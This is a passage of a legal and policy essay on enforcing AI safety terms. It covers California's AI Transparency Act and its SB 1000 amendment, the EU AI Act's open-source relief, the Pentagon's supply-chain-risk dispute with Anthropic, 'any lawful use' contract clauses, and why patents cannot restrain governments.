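The marker is of little use if a licensee can switch it off, so the original text, in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), backed the contract duty to preserve it by requiring a provider to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee had disabled it. The licensee then had to stop using the system, and state or local government lawyers could ask a court to enforce this. The EPA had similarly used contracts to impose the refuge rule for Bt corn.

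The California Legislature postponed the act from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and the contract duty then lasted less than two months. On September 30 an amendment, SB 1000, replaced it with immediate effect. Under the enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, the procedure is now:

1. A provider that licenses its system tells the licensee what the act requires of licensees.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's permission or send a notice of the violation.
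3. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and to tell the provider which it did.
4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports doing neither, the provider informs the state attorney general.

A licensee can therefore keep running a system without the marker for a week after the provider finds out, compared with four days under the original act. In return, a licensee who made an honest mistake can correct it and keep the product.

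SB 1000 also broadened the act, which originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

### What the statute adds to a private term

The duties California imposes don't depend on a copyright or on anyone's agreement to a license. They also make the developer's willingness to sue less important, because a provider must act once it knows about a breach, and the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can seek $5,000 for each violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for a provider, so one that ignored a known breach for 30 days could owe $150,000. That is a serious sum for a small company but a minor one for a large company.

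Suppose the model in the worked case generates images, and the first user removes the hidden marker instead of the safety filter. The marker duty probably applies to the first user directly, because they have produced a modified system that people in California can download. GitHub, which opposed part of the amendment, also read the law as directly covering developers who modify and deploy AI systems. The second user may be covered too, since a product built on the model is arguably a new system. However, someone who runs the reposted model unchanged could argue that they produced nothing.

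The law will soon apply to the repost as well. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't meet the marker requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). If the developer told the site that the marker was missing, the site could hardly claim not to know. Unlike a DMCA notice, this message wouldn't require a copyright claim. This may be the most useful part of the act for open-weight models. However, a cautious site might remove any model whose compliance it can't easily judge.

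The act does less to help anyone detect breaches. It states that providers don't have to monitor or investigate their licensees. A provider also has some reason not to look, because its duty to act begins only when it knows of a violation. But it is easy to check whether a marker is missing. Anyone can generate an image with the licensee's product and upload it to the provider's free tool. If the tool finds no marker, they can tell the provider, which then has 72 hours to respond.

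None of this protects a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A legislature could apply the same procedure to filters, but it would have to define an adequate filter, and testing a filter is much harder than checking for a marker.

### Revoking a permission that nobody needs

The original act required providers to revoke licenses to models that copyright probably doesn't protect. Under copyright law alone, revocation would often achieve nothing. The act avoided this problem by separately requiring licensees to stop using a model once their license was revoked. That duty came from the state, and a legislature can impose it even if the licensor owns no rights in the model.

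Someone who downloaded unprotected weights without agreeing to any terms might deny being a licensee, and might also argue that federal copyright law preempts a state order to stop using copied material. The preemption argument seems weak, because the aim is to make AI content identifiable, and California lets people continue once they restore the marker.

Irrevocable licenses caused a bigger political fight. A June 2026 draft of SB 1000 still required providers to terminate a violator's permission. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on one another's work. They preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, which lets developers simply tell later users about good practice in a model's documentation. The technology industry group TechNet also complained that the draft made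 developers police other people's compliance, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, a blog post for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2026) called the coalition's argument sophistry. Copyleft licenses already end when someone breaks them, and permissive licenses let a distributor add its own terms. Kühn also thought the dispute was moot because the AI systems in wide use aren't open source. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization that works with video, proposed stricter license terms that would require a licensed system to update the marker even after a minor edit.

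Kühn is right about copyleft, but adding a term to a permissive license works only for future releases and can't withdraw permission people already have. For example, Black Forest Labs released its image generator FLUX.1 schnell under Apache 2.0, which makes the copyright permission irrevocable.

The final law mostly resolved the conflict by letting a provider send a notice instead of terminating the license. A provider no longer has to include any particular license term and only has to tell licensees about duties that the statute itself imposes. California started by requiring a license term and ended up regulating licensees directly, which suggests that a legislature with the power to regulate licensees has little need for the license.

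### Having officials approve licenses

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration discussed government review of model licenses, which would be more intrusive than California's law. The agency decided not to recommend restricting open weights at that time and wanted the government to monitor the risks first.

Official review of licenses could catch bad drafting. A reviewer could have asked for a definition of "evil" in the JSON license, or made BigScience say which of its license terms were conditions. Review would also partly answer the objection that companies are privately making rules for the public. But approval wouldn't bind someone who never accepted the license, and it wouldn't help anyone discover a breach. It would also delay every release, which seems excessive for a student sharing a small model. Publishing a few approved licenses that developers could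 adopt without seeking permission would provide most of the benefit without the delay.

### The European Union's relief for open-source models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

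Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt developers of open-source models from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The license also has to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

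A developer could therefore lose this relief by adding a use restriction. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or restricts companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licenses don't qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate license.

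The guidelines are more lenient about safety terms. A license can still qualify if it restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. A weapons ban should qualify easily. BLOOM's ban on all medical advice is more doubtful, because it covers a lot of harmless advice. A duty to keep a safety filter is harder to fit within this exception, because it limits modification as well as use. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could disagree.

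The relief is too small to influence many large developers. It mainly saves paperwork, and it isn't available for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model gains nothing under this rule by dropping its safety terms. A small developer might gain, because a standard permissive license avoids any argument over whether a restriction is proportionate. To that extent, the EU rule adds slightly to the existing trend toward licenses without safety terms.

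### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). They later disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

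Anthropic was in a much better position than a developer whose weights anyone can download. Its model was closed and it was negotiating directly with a known customer, so it didn't need a copyright in the weights. It wanted only two fairly narrow limits. If a private safety term can work anywhere, it should work under these conditions.

In February 2026, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by accusing Anthropic of endangering national security, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk in letters dated March 3. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received this designation before.

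The Pentagon issued two designations, each under a different statute, and Anthropic challenged both on March 9. It filed one case in a federal court in San Francisco. The other had to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the statute used for that designation allows review only there (A&O Shearman, 2026).

The designations didn't ban Claude from the wider economy. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers said contractors could still use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the designation even allowed a contractor to use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately forbade it.

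### How the courts ruled

The San Francisco court blocked one designation on March 26 while the case continued, then ruled against the government in August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In the judge's view, the Pentagon was punishing the company for criticizing the Pentagon's position on the use of AI.

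The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and in April refused to pause the other designation. MeriTalk reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract.

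Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse still expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defense work, even though another court has found the parallel designation illegal.

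### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on its responsibility for national defense. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that can change the model has some power over military operations. The supplier and the military may also define an autonomous weapon differently, and the middle of a war is a bad time to settle the definition. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a software company shouldn't add its own rules.

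Anthropic's lawyer replied at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawyer also argued that Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures before using a designation normally reserved for companies from adversary countries. Anthropic says the same legal principles affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

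The Pentagon has good reason not to build a weapons program around a model whose maker objects to the program. That justifies buying a different model, but it doesn't obviously justify designating the company a supply chain risk. The designation also gives other developers a reason not to ask for safety terms, which may matter more than its effect on this one contract.

The Pentagon's argument about democracy is similar to Henderson and Lemley's objection to rules made by "private fiat". The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if Congress had debated these uses and permitted them. "All lawful purposes" includes anything Congress has not yet forbidden, and technology often changes faster than surveillance law. If Congress banned the two uses itself, Anthropic would hardly need the contract terms.

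Anthropic is contesting whether the government may penalize it for insisting on its safety conditions. A win would protect a developer's freedom to offer a model on such conditions, but even a complete victory would not make the Pentagon accept them. The government could still buy from a competitor such as OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Pentagon in late February.

A developer can enforce its terms most reliably by controlling how the model behaves, but the D.C. Circuit treated that control as a reason to distrust the supplier. A developer could reassure a government customer by promising not to change the model without the customer's consent. It would then have to rely on the contract to enforce its terms, and it might never learn of a breach on a classified network.

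### Contracts that require all lawful uses

A government can avoid this kind of dispute by putting its own terms into the contract from the start. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a clause with a similar aim.

Under a rule like this, a vendor that insists on a use restriction loses the sale. A company with many private customers can afford that, but a startup that sells mainly to the military probably can't. The rule may also push agencies toward open-weight models under permissive licenses, which allow any use and give the developer no control over the copy an agency runs.

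Under the clause, an agency still has to obey the Constitution, surveillance statutes and its own regulations. But the developer loses the ability to enforce a stricter limit, or to object when it thinks the agency has interpreted the law too loosely.

Governments can also use their buying power to impose safety conditions. An agency could require vendors to keep a safety filter, test it regularly and report failures, and could withhold payment from those that don't. It would not need a copyright or patent to enforce these terms, because it controls the payment.

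### Why a patent can't stop a government

A US patent gives a developer little power to restrain the federal government. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code allows the patent owner to sue only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner brings the claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can't order the government to stop.

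The statute also protects contractors from patent suits when they use an invention for the government with its authorization or consent. Congress added this protection in 1918, after the Navy warned that manufacturers were reluctant to take war contracts for fear of being sued.

Suppose the developer in the worked case has patented the way its model runs and licenses the patent for everything except weapons. If the Army runs the model in a weapon anyway, the statute lets it continue, and the developer can only claim a reasonable royalty. That royalty might be very small, because the developer licenses the patent to everyone else for free.

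Copyright wouldn't give the developer a better result. Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyrighted works, so even if a court found that copyright protects the weights, it could award only money. Breach of a contract by the government also normally leads to money damages rather than an order to stop.

The government can benefit from its power to override patents without using it. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, US officials suggested they might override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer agreed to a much lower price. A safety licensor would bargain under the same threat. It could ask the government to respect a weapons ban, but both sides would know that the government could ignore the ban and pay compensation.

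State governments are in almost the opposite position from the federal government. In *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed the states' immunity from patent damages. A patent owner can still ask a federal court to order a state official to stop infringing, but must meet the usual test for an injunction. A patent might therefore be more useful for stopping a state police force from using a surveillance technique than for stopping a federal agency.

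Patents are no more promising against foreign governments, even if the owner has a patent in the right country. World Trade Organization rules let members use patented inventions for public, non-commercial purposes without the owner's consent if they pay adequate compensation, and Britain has long allowed this under "Crown use". A government that wants a technique for its own military can also decline to enforce the patent.

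Section 1498 lets the government use a patented method, but it doesn't make a company hand over secret weights or keep a hosted model running. To get those, the government needs the company's cooperation or another law, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritize defense contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether that act could force a developer to remove a safeguard. A developer that wants to restrain a government therefore has more leverage from keeping its weights secret than from owning a patent, but the government's dispute with Anthropic shows that using this leverage can be expensive.
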